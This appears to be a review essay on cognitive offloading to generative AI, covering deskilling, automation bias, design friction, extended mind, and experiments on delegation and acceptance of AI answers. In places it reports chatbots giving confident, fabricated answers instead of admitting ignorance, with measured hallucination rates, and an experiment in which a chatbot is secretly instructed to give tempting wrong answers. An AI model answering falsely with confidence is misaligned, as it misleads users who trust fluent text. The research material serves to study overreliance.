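# Cognitive offloading to generative AI: reliance, skill, independent judgement and the role of friction in design

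## What it means to hand thinking to an AI

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a list, a calculator or an AI system, to reduce the mental work a task needs. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, have widened what people can offload. Suppose the manager of a small foundation can fund only one of two grant applications. She pastes both into a chatbot and asks which to fund and why. Within seconds, it writes a finished letter in favour of the second applicant, with three reasons. The reasons look sound, and she signs the letter after changing only the greeting.

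An outsider could not easily tell whether anything has gone wrong. The second applicant may well be the better one, and the manager might have reached the same decision after an hour's reading. Any problem would appear when the losing applicant calls to ask what counted against the proposal. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) describes a graduate student in a similar position. She has a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) draft the argument of a review article, refines the phrasing, and later struggles to defend the argument because the reasoning was never hers. Both examples are invented, so they illustrate the worry but are not evidence of how common it is.

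### Lists, calculators and satellite navigation

The usual definition of offloading comes from *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert. They define it as physical action that changes the information processing a task requires, so that the task is less mentally demanding. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The definition is neutral on whether offloading is good or bad.

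Risko and Gilbert also proposed that offloading depends on metacognition, meaning a person's judgement of their own knowledge and thinking, including whether they need help. People who misjudge their own abilities may therefore offload badly, according to the highlights of their article, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*.

Familiar tools take over very different amounts of a task. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (Richmond and Taylor, 2025) gives the example of a shopping list, which only stores what the shopper would otherwise have to remember. A calculator does the arithmetic inside a larger problem, but the student still has to work out which sum to do. Satellite navigation does nearly all the work of finding the way. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) takes this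 contrast from Heersmink, who separates tools that do a minor, routine part of a task from tools that do most or all of it.

The evidence that people lose skills by relying on a tool is weaker for calculators than for satellite navigation. Kelly and Burkell report that 72% of respondents to a magazine survey in the mid-1970s opposed giving calculators to seventh graders, and that a common fear was that basic arithmetic skills would decline. That mostly did not happen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. For satellite navigation, a systematic review by Miola and colleagues, summarised by Kelly and Burkell, found that heavier users know their surroundings less well and rate their own sense of direction lower. Part of this difference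 arises because people who learn routes poorly use navigation aids more.

Kelly and Burkell note that pupils typically learn arithmetic before they are allowed to use a calculator, whereas a new driver with satellite navigation may never learn to find the way. Losing a skill through lack of use is called deskilling, while failing to acquire it because a tool did the work during training is called never-skilling. Someone who never acquired the skill has no earlier level to fall back to.

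### What generative AI adds

Generative AI produces text, computer code or images in response to a request. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* that search engines take over memory and calculators take over computation, while generative AI can take over reasoning, synthesis and evaluation. It can also do smaller tasks, depending only on what the user types. Kelly and Burkell point out that the same chatbot can proofread a document, which resembles using a calculator, or write a whole essay from a short prompt, which resembles using satellite navigation.

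The foundation manager had the chatbot read the applications, choose what to compare them on, weigh them and write the justification. The choice of what to compare is the easiest of these to overlook. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, argues that AI can change who works on a problem and also, through summaries, labels and restatements, how a person represents it. A restatement may open up a vague question, or it may narrow the question too early and hide half-formed doubts. If the chatbot's letter compares the applicants on cost per person helped, the manager is now thinking about that measure, whether or not it is what her foundation cares about most.

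Writers disagree on how broadly to define "offloading". Kuhn and colleagues use the word only for delegating the thinking that builds understanding, and call delegating routine work "outsourcing". Both count as offloading in Risko and Gilbert's sense, and whether a given case does harm is a separate question. Shaw and Nave call the extreme case "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no checking. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts this with handing a tool one narrow subtask.

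### Effort, skill and control

Cognitive agency is a person's capacity to form, check and revise their own judgements and to choose which thinking to delegate. Kuhn and colleagues use a related term, epistemic agency, which also includes taking responsibility for how one arrives at what one claims to know. Under either definition, a person can delegate a task and keep their agency. For example, a manager exercises agency when she decides to have the chatbot format a letter but to choose the grantee herself.

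A person who delegates thinking to an AI can put less effort into the present task, lose skill for later tasks, or lose control over their own judgement. Any of these can happen without the others.

People usually hand thinking to an AI to save effort. When a manager saves an hour this way, she loses something only if doing the work herself would have benefited her in another way.

Delegating one letter has no measurable effect on the manager's skill, but if she delegates every letter for two years, she gets no practice at weighing applications. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish learned skills like this one, which people build and keep through practice, from basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. They expect any damage to be mainly to the skills people hand over, because basic abilities are hard to change. Training on cognitive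 tasks generally improves performance on those tasks and little else. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, would have different effects.

Control is harder to observe. Ru distinguishes carrying out a step from governing the activity, which means setting the goal and the standard of evidence, deciding when to stop, and making the final judgement. A person can let an AI do all the searching and calculating and still govern. A person can also give up control while typing every word of a report, by following a framing and criteria that came from a chatbot. If Ru is right, the number of prompts a person sends is a poor measure of how much control they have kept. Ru offers a theoretical framework with testable propositions but no original data.

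Zhu and colleagues surveyed 589 university students and early-career knowledge workers in three waves about two ways of using AI. In "dependent" offloading, the user lets the AI do the core thinking. In "autonomous" offloading, the user treats its output as temporary support for their own thinking. The two habits were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so a person can easily have both. Dependent offloading was associated with a stronger sense of having ceded decisions to the AI, which in turn was associated with lower self-ratings of independent judgement. Yet people reported similar immediate benefits from both habits. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot establish cause, but it suggests that users may be unable to tell from how a session felt whether they stayed in charge of it.

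### Fast answers, slow checks

Much of the research on AI reliance borrows from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, nearly effortless intuition and slower, effortful deliberation. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, illustrates the theory with a game in which drawing a red marble wins a prize. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but people often prefer the large one because it holds more red marbles. On the standard account, intuition favors the large tray, and only deliberation about the proportions would correct the mistake. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a version in which fast processes produce a default answer that people keep unless slower reasoning overrides it. De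 Neys, however, finds no solid evidence that intuition can't produce the supposedly deliberate answers.

That dispute does not affect the more modest observation that people often stop at the first answer that seems good enough. Some people stop more readily than others. Psychologists measure a trait called need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking.

When the first answer comes from a machine, the risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. The manager shows it if she reads the chatbot's three reasons closely but never opens the losing applicant's budget. In a companion paper, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), Margondai and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey and count reduced vigilance and uncritical acceptance among the most consistently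 documented findings of automation research. That research is older than chatbots, and much of it concerns narrower systems.

Automation bias is a way of handling evidence, while overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong, or more often than the system's accuracy warrants. One can occur without the other. Someone who follows a nearly faultless system without checking its output relies on it heavily, but may rarely be wrong to do so.

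Metacognition ought to catch the remaining cases, but it can fail because a person who has just read a good argument may feel that they have thought the matter through.

### Performance and learning

Performance is how well the work comes out now, with whatever help is available. Learning is a lasting change in what a person can do, and it shows only later, when the person works without AI. Performance is a poor guide to learning. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, in which offloading improved performance on the immediate task but lowered scores on a memory test that participants had not expected.

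Studies of AI in education do not always distinguish between doing a task well with AI and learning from it. Kuhn and colleagues cite a criticism by Weidlich and colleagues that much of the research reporting learning benefits from generative AI measured how students did while they still had the tool. Such a study can show that AI helps with homework, but not that the student learned anything from doing it.

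Desirable difficulties partly explain the gap. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork use this term for demands that slow a person down during practice but improve later retention. According to an article on AI and learning from IE University in Spain, an AI that removes the difficulty may also remove the learning, but difficulty alone is not enough because students have to be willing to stay with it.

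Kuhn and colleagues use cognitive load theory to distinguish the difficulties worth keeping from the rest. The theory starts from the limits of working memory. Confusing instructions use up working memory without helping people learn, while constructing an explanation uses it in a way that builds understanding. An AI that takes over formatting, or steps the learner has long since mastered, leaves more working memory for learning, but one that drafts the argument removes the effort that builds understanding. By this reasoning, a manager who has written hundreds of grant letters loses little by delegating the wording, but a trainee who has written only a few could lose a good deal.

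### Two kinds of friction

Friction is any step, delay, cost or demand for effort between wanting an answer and having it. Frictionless design removes such obstacles so that a complete answer comes at once. It grew out of the usability tradition, which aimed to spare people needless effort with machines. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes friction in that tradition as poor usability, such as unintuitive navigation, cluttered screens and slow responses. These use up attention without helping anyone think, and they make people give up. Removing them was plainly right, and Xu and colleagues, who otherwise fiercely criticise frictionless AI, grant that keeping effort low is still sensible for low-stakes lookups.

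The same rule causes problems when designers apply it to a product whose output is a judgement. Someone booking a flight has done most of the thinking before the form appears, so every click a designer removes is a gain. In the grant decision, the thinking happened in some of the steps between question and answer. Removing those steps cuts out that thinking and also makes the result easy to read, and people often mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they take something in, for a sign that it is true.

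A step that adds friction can be judged by the mental work it requires. Logging in twice or waiting for a page to load does not help the manager decide. But if she has to write down which applicant she favours, and why, before she sees the chatbot's letter, she has to read the applications. A step like this, which interrupts automatic acceptance, is called a cognitive forcing function. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction between clutter and useful effort, and propose "scaffolded cognitive friction", in which AI systems present users with structured disagreements.

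The answer to the test for a given step depends on the person, because people bring different knowledge to it. A box that requires written reasons may make a newcomer think for the first time about what the foundation is for, but it is unnecessary for a colleague who settled the matter at yesterday's meeting.

Xu and colleagues also tried to measure how far researchers favour frictionless design. They used an automated classifier to sort papers on AI and human-computer interaction from 2023 to early 2026, and kept only the 1,223 it sorted with high confidence, out of a pool of about 8,000. The classifier assigned 67.3% of the 2026 papers in this sample to the frictionless camp. Because they excluded most of the pool and the classifier had no task-specific training examples, the figure is only a rough indication that ease of use remains the dominant goal.

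### Is the tool part of the thinker?

All of this assumes that the manager and the chatbot are separate. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned that sort of boundary in 1998. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as someone else would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he opens the notebook. They counted the notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what is written in it without checking.

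On this extended-mind view, it is a mistake to say that people hand their thinking over to a reliable tool, because their thinking includes the tool. Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, applies the view to current systems and holds that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature. The view does not require the chatbot to understand anything; *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) points out that a pen-and-paper diagram does not understand the proof it helps someone construct. The essay also uses cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own cognitive processes, to argue against institutional constraints on thinking with AI. By the same argument, if a tool is part of a person's thinking, adding friction to the tool interferes with that thinking.

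Chatbots fit Otto's conditions badly, though. Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but Margondai and colleagues observe in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that users should not automatically endorse a language model's output. By their reading, someone who uses a chatbot well is consulting it, and the user who most resembles Otto is the one who checks least. Clark and Chalmers also mentioned a condition they thought open to argument, that Otto had consciously accepted the address earlier, when he wrote it down. The manager had not previously accepted the three reasons in her letter, because she first saw them on the screen, already attached to a conclusion.

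People who take extended cognition seriously also worry that AI will substitute for thinking. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, work within that tradition but see a risk that generative AI will diminish students' cognitive activity by substituting for it. Clark told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading" can happen, and he worries that people will be vulnerable if online services become unavailable.

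Defenders of offloading can reply that people raised the same alarm about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that written text will make its users forgetful, and no collapse followed. In *The Silent Cost*, Margondai and colleagues accept this history but argue that AI is different because it can substitute for judgement itself, companies often build it to maximise engagement, and personalised systems adapt to their users, unlike calculators. The last two points depend on the product, and Margondai and colleagues concede that the point about adaptation does not apply to a system that retains nothing about its users. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, they are more guarded, and call the idea that generative AI differs from earlier tools a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support.

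The extended-mind view weakens one part of the case against offloading. If the chatbot is always available, it matters less whether the manager can write such letters without it, much as few people now need to do long division on paper. The view does less to answer the concern about control, because constant access to the chatbot does not help her notice that its letter weighed the two applicants by a standard her foundation does not use.

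## How people decide whether to think or to ask

The foundation manager decided on her own to ask the chatbot for the letter. Researchers who study offloading usually treat that decision as a comparison of benefits and drawbacks.

### Weighing an answer against the effort

In its simplest form, asking is the better choice when

(chance the AI is right × value of a right answer) − cost of asking > (own chance of being right × value of a right answer) − cost of effort

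The effort of asking includes opening the program, writing the prompt and reading the reply. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and effort is measured on the same scale. The manager has a 0.7 chance of reaching the answer herself, which takes 0.3 of effort. The AI has a 0.9 chance of being right, and asking it takes 0.05. Asking is then worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 and thinking is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40, so asking is better by 0.45.

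The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much of the advantage of asking can come from saved effort. The AI's better accuracy contributes only 0.20 of the 0.45. If the AI were right just 60% of the time, less often than the manager, asking would still be better by 0.15. That would be a sensible choice for a trivial question. But if a right answer were worth 5 instead of 1, asking the same AI would be worse by 0.25.

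The comparison so far leaves out what the manager gains later from having practised. With that included, thinking is the better choice only if the practice is worth more than 0.45 to her. It might be for a trainee with years of grant letters ahead, but it almost certainly isn't for someone who will never write another. If added friction raises the burden of asking by 0.15, to 0.20, the threshold falls to 0.30. This changes the best choice only for people whose practice is worth between 0.30 and 0.45. Someone whose practice is worth 0.10 is still better off asking, but ends up 0.15 worse off than without the friction.

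*Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) presents a formal model of the same kind for memory. Keeping something in mind uses limited capacity that could go to something else, while setting a reminder requires a small physical action and reminders have practically unlimited room. Simulations with these two assumptions reproduce several experimental findings, including that people offload more when they have more to remember and when their memory is poorer. On this account, effort feels burdensome because it leaves less capacity for other thinking, so the same effort would feel more burdensome to the manager on a busy afternoon.

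*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who doesn't yet understand a problem. They can delegate the decision to an AI with no effort, or they can use some of their attention to find out what the decision involves. They choose as well as they can given what they believe the AI will do. If that belief is wrong, they may delegate when they should have looked into the decision themselves.

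### Misjudging one's own ability

People can only act on their own estimates of these quantities. If the manager thinks her chance of being right is 0.5 when it is really 0.7, asking seems better by 0.65. If the practice is worth 0.5 to her, she will ask even though she would do better to think.

The most careful measurements of this kind of error come from experiments on reminders, which involve no AI. In *Optimal Use of Reminders*, Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments in which people could rely on memory and earn full points for each item they remembered, or use reminders and earn fewer. Participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, while remembering to drag certain circles to a different side. To set a reminder, they moved one of these circles next to its correct side in advance.

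A later review, *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), explains how this reveals a bias. If each item remembered unaided is worth 10 points, someone who remembers 55% of items earns an average of 5.5 points per item. If reminders give perfect accuracy, that person should rely on memory when an item recalled with a reminder is worth 5 points, and switch to reminders when it is worth 6. The researchers also made everyone use each method on some trials, so they could calculate the right switching point for each person.

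Participants chose reminders more often than was optimal, even when they earned money for choosing well. This bias was stronger in people who underestimated their memory, and it disappeared when people were advised which method was likely to earn more. But misjudged ability explained only part of the bias. According to the review, one group became overconfident after easy practice and positive feedback, yet still overused reminders. Sachdeva and Gilbert later found that paying people for performance reduced the bias without removing it, which suggests that people were also avoiding mental effort.

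"Optimal" here means earning the most points. A participant who gives up half a point to avoid a tiring task may be making a good trade, so some of the measured bias could be a preference rather than a mistake.

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tested whether better self-knowledge leads to better choices about using reminders. Participants without training expected to remember 47% of items unaided but remembered about 65%. The break-even value of a reminder (10 × accuracy with memory ÷ accuracy with reminders) averaged 6.66 points for this group, but they switched to reminders at 5.06, a bias of 1.60 points towards reminders. A second group did five practice rounds in which they predicted their score and then saw the real one, and their bias was about half as large, at 0.81 points. The pattern held in a second experiment with 416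 people, where making predictions without feedback did not help. Earlier training in Engeler and Gilbert (2020), *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, had made people's self-estimates more accurate without changing their use of reminders. Ngai and Gilbert used a more sensitive version of the task and paid a bonus to the top half of scorers, so their result may depend on people having a reason to choose carefully.

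Using tools too little also hurts performance. In the 2020 experiments, people forgot roughly 45% of items when they relied on memory and roughly 5% when they used reminders. The review describes a study in which older adults overestimated their memory and did not make up for their poorer recall even when reminders were available. Someone who avoids tools to keep their mind in shape gives up a large and certain benefit.

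### Misjudging what the AI will save

People deciding whether to ask an AI have to estimate its ability as well as their own. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events and offered them advice from ChatGPT. Asking took only a couple of clicks because the researchers had already written the prompt. Participants asked for advice on 81% of the events, and 126 of them asked every time. They asked more when they were confident in the AI and less when they were confident in themselves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports the same two influences on delegation, and that belief in the AI's accuracy had the larger effect.

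Confidence can be a poor guide to whether to think or ask because it doesn't closely follow ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which people delegated knowledge work to AI poorly because they misjudged their own knowledge.

People also misjudge the effort involved in thinking or asking. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 US adults on simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a misspelled word in a sentence. When a chatbot was available, people used it on 47% of tasks, whereas a separate group who only read the tasks said they would want AI for 33%. On the easier versions, the figures were 38% and 20%. The gap may partly reflect the chatbot's position directly below the answer box, and some participants tried it out of curiosity.

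In the second experiment, one group predicted how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would need, and another group did the tasks, randomly assigned to work with or without AI. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, too little to distinguish from chance. On the easier versions, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. People predicted the time without AI well, but they expected tasks with AI to take 43 seconds when they took 86. People spent more than half of that time writing the prompt. A faster model would not help much, because the chatbot in a companion study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), replied in less than three seconds.

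The AI reduced people's effort by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 they had predicted. This error came from overestimating how hard the task would be alone. In terms of the model, people underestimated the burden of asking and overestimated the effort of thinking for themselves, and both mistakes favour asking. The companion study found that people who dislike thinking expected AI to save them more time. How often people used AI made no difference to the size of the error.

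People do not necessarily learn from experience that asking is slower. In their third experiment, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Scarampi and Gilbert had found a similar pattern with reminders, where people tended to keep using whichever method they had previously been made to use. Inertia may explain both results, although AI help might also shift the reference point against which people judge effort.

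These tasks each took less than five minutes, and the paid online participants had little at stake. The manager is probably right that she saves an hour of reading, but she may be wrong about how hard the reading would have been or how well she would have judged the applications.

### Raising the price of asking

If people take effort into account, they should use a tool less when it is harder to use. Chiu and Gilbert (2023), in *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, found this with reminders. People set fewer reminders when setting one took more physical effort, however much they had to remember. The effect was largest at intermediate memory loads. Chiu and Gilbert had not predicted this, but it makes sense if a little extra effort matters most when the choice between setting a reminder and relying on memory is close.

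In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI help and also measured what people learned. Their 124 participants, all US adults with degrees, solved logic puzzles in which five rules fixed the order of six objects. Everyone first worked alone for about eight minutes. Wu and colleagues then randomly assigned people to 20 minutes with no AI, with AI help at 0.1 points per request, or with AI help at 0.18 points per request. Finally, everyone worked alone again.

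A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Five requests would reveal the whole solution if each showed a new object, leaving the participant with half a point at the low price and a tenth of a point at the high one. The financial stakes were tiny, since a point in the middle phase was worth 15 cents. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave the right position, but participants did not know how accurate it was.

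| | No AI | High price (0.18) | Low price (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average requests in the middle phase | – | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain from first to last phase, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Average time per puzzle in the last phase, in seconds | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The averages fall in the order expected from the model: with cheaper help, people asked twice as often and improved less. But the statistical support is weak. The difference in requests and the difference in gains between the low-price group and the group without AI are significant only in one-sided tests at p < 0.10. Ordinary two-sided tests would give p-values of roughly 0.14 and 0.2, which most researchers would not count as evidence of a difference. Accuracy in the last phase was nearly the same in all three groups (p = 0.91). The clearest result is that the low-price group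 ended up slower than the other two. Wu and colleagues also excluded eight people whose own account of their AI use did not match the logs, a criterion that could remove people only from the groups with AI.

In the last phase, participants who had asked for help managed 3.42 correct objects per minute, against 3.86 for everyone else. This comparison is not randomised, because Wu and colleagues assigned the price but participants decided whether to ask, and 33 of the 82 with access never did. People who found the puzzles hard may have asked more, and they might have done worse at the end anyway.

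The number of requests also doesn't show how people used the help. A participant who struggles for two minutes before requesting one hint gets the same count as one who requests it immediately. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated a "solo share", the fraction of the time on each puzzle that a person spent before first asking for help, averaged over the middle phase. A puzzle solved without any request counts as entirely solo.

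They then fitted a Bayesian model that treats ability as a hidden quantity, which accuracy and speed reveal only imperfectly. A person's final ability is their initial ability plus a change, where

change = average gain + (a × initial ability) + (b × solo share) + individual variation

Including initial ability matters because weaker solvers had more room to improve and tended to gain more. The estimate for b was 0.125 on a standardised scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.002 to 0.246. For otherwise average people, each additional minute of solo work, out of 20, was associated with 1.5% higher predicted accuracy in the last phase and 2.5% faster answers. When Wu and colleagues replaced solo share with the number of requests, the estimate was almost exactly zero.

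That fits the idea that learning depends on how much people work things out before getting help. It is still a correlation, and a fragile one, because when the model also included the price groups, the interval for b ran from −0.017 to 0.245 and no longer excluded zero. The model based on solo share was only modestly better than the one based on requests at predicting the results of people left out of the fitting. Solo share is also a crude measure, since it counts idle time before a request as independent work but leaves out any hard thinking after a hint. Participants also chose their own solo share, and those who held off asking may simply have been more motivated. Separating motivation from practice would take an experiment that randomly assigned some people to attempt each puzzle before they could ask, for instance by delaying or locking the help button.

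## How fluent answers come to be accepted without checking

People who get an answer from a chatbot must decide whether to check it, and the writing may give them little reason to. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked three leading chatbots an obscure question: what vehicle does Monica drive in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*? ChatGPT answered that she drives a scooter, which she later uses to deliver pizzas. Gemini answered that she has no car and takes the bus. Claude answered that she drives a 2016 Toyota Auris, and cited an online database of cars in films. In the film, she drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. All three answers read well and contain the sort of detail people expect from someone who has seen the film.

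### Ease of reading

In 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked students to rate how likely various plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared in every session, although the students had learned nothing new about them. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found in 1999 that legibility could have a similar effect. People judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true slightly more often when the colour of the text stood out from the background than when it nearly merged with it. In both experiments, few people could have known the answers, so they had little else to base their judgements on.

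The usual explanation is that people take processing fluency as a sign of truth. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that polished prose used to require effort, which gave readers some reason to trust the writer. Generative AI has made polished prose almost effortless to produce, whether or not the content is true, so readers who still treat polish as a sign of truth will trust such text too readily.

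The same paper reports a test with 81 people. Without any added signal about sources, they rated fluent but false AI text at 6.28 on average and true text at 5.78, a difference well within chance (p = 0.43), so they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. But both kinds of text were fluent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, and clumsy false text might have fooled them too.

It isn't clear that AI text is easier to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used a model that predicts reading times to compare human texts with AI rewrites of them. The model predicted 1.57% more time per word for the rewrites (233.4 milliseconds against 229.9), but slightly less time in total because they were shorter, at 496 words on average against 511. Differences this small are unlikely to explain much of the trust readers place in AI text.

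How readable people find a text may matter more. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited scientific abstracts and were more confident in their edits when the starting draft came from an AI. Perceived readability statistically accounted for most of that difference, but this is a correlation, and people may have rated their texts as more readable because they were confident. When nobody knew where the drafts came from, reviewers accepted abstracts that began as AI drafts about as often as the others, so the extra confidence did not reflect a better result.

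*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) offers some evidence against a fluency effect in conversations with AI. Neither the length of an AI assistant's answers nor their score on a standard readability formula predicted how far people were persuaded. But the experiment varied the assistant's warmth and how closely it tailored answers to the user, and both changed the length and readability of the text, so it can't cleanly separate the effects of these four factors. Still, the fluency effect is much better established for short factual statements than for chatbot answers.

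### Confident tone and complete answers

Human experts who are unsure usually show it, but AI systems can remove signs of doubt even when the original author included them. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed scientific texts along a chain of AI systems and asked readers to rate the first and last versions. Trust in a carefully hedged text rose from 3.56 to 4.30, and trust in an assertive one rose from 3.19 to 4.36, although the evidence behind the texts had not changed. There was less sign of an effect on what readers intended to do, so a confident tone may do more to make a text sound authoritative than to persuade people to act on it.

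A tone like this would do little harm if it accompanied only correct answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, although only one other model answered more questions correctly. In the firm's October tests, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

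The difference matters to a user who sees only the answers. Suppose two models each get 65% of a set of hard questions right. If the first guesses on 59% of the rest and the second on 4%, about 24% of the answers the first gives are wrong, compared with about 2% for the second. But a model with a low rate isn't necessarily useful. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. Because the firm chooses difficult questions, none of these figures is an error rate for everyday use.

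A complete answer may also discourage checking. The foundation manager received a finished letter, with no visible gap to fill. Xu and colleagues connect this with the need for cognitive closure, the desire for a definite answer and an end to uncertainty. On their account, a coherent explanation satisfies that desire, so people stop looking for evidence. They conclude that AI explanations can increase overreliance, although designers usually add them to prevent it.

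*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) extends the argument to models that display their reasoning step by step, which may make users more certain and more willing to defer. It also notes that a person who argues well about one subject can often argue well about another, because human abilities tend to go together. A user who sees an AI reason well about a tax form may therefore trust it in a mental health crisis, where it could be far less reliable. Neither paper tests these claims with its own experiments.

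### Trust and evidence in one model

Prior trust and the evidence in front of a person can both lead to acceptance, and it helps to keep them apart. Psychologists often describe quick two-way choices with a drift-diffusion model. It represents a person's leaning as a point on a line between "reject" at 0 and "accept" at a. The point starts at z. Evidence then moves it at an average rate v, which is positive if the evidence favours the answer and negative if it counts against it, while random noise of size s pushes the point back and forth. The person decides when it reaches either end. The probability that it reaches "accept" first is

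P(accept) = (1 − exp(−2vz/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2va/s²))

For illustration, if a = 2 and s = 1, a neutral person starts at z = 1 and a trusting one might start at z = 1.6.

| Starting point | Evidence | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (z = 1) | Against the answer (v = −0.5) | 27% |
| Trusting (z = 1.6) | Against the answer (v = −0.5) | 62% |
| Trusting (z = 1.6) | Strongly against (v = −1) | 44% |
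| Neutral (z = 1) | For the answer (v = 0.5) | 73% |
| Trusting (z = 1.6) | For the answer (v = 0.5) | 92% |

The trusting person accepts 62% of wrong answers even though the evidence points against them. Doubling the strength of the evidence, for instance by opening the losing applicant's budget, lowers acceptance to 44%, still well above the neutral person's 27%. Requiring more evidence before accepting has a larger effect in this example. If the trusting person keeps the same starting point but moves the "accept" end from 2 to 3, acceptance falls from 62% to 21%.

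But trust also helps people accept right answers, as the last two rows show. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. With evidence of strength 0.5 in either direction, the neutral person makes the right decision 73% of the time. The trusting person does equally well, and decides faster, if the AI is right about 65% of the time. The trusting person decides correctly 87% of the time if the AI is right 90% of the time, but only 65% of the time if the AI is right half the time.

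Xu and colleagues propose this kind of model for AI advice but haven't fitted it to data. They suggest that habitual use of fluent AI moves the starting point close to "accept", so people need very little evidence and decide very quickly. Their remedy is an AI that argues against the first answer, which is supposed to move the starting point back to neutral. This is doubtful, because the starting point describes a person's leaning before the evidence arrives. A counterargument shown alongside the answer is evidence, so it should mainly change v. Response times could help distinguish the two effects, because a shifted starting point and weaker evidence produce different patterns of fast and slow errors.

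### The rigged assistant

The best-known experiments on accepting AI answers are in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Shaw and Nave add a "System 3", reasoning done outside the head by an AI, to the intuition and deliberation of dual-process theory. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person still deliberates and uses what the AI supplies, from cognitive surrender, in which the person has at most a brief intuition and then adopts the AI's answer without deliberating. The usual definition of offloading is broader and covers both.

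Their participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 121 people to solve puzzles alone and 238 to solve them with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short rationale in both cases. Participants could ignore the chatbot, ask it anything, and type any answer.

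People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed accurate advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

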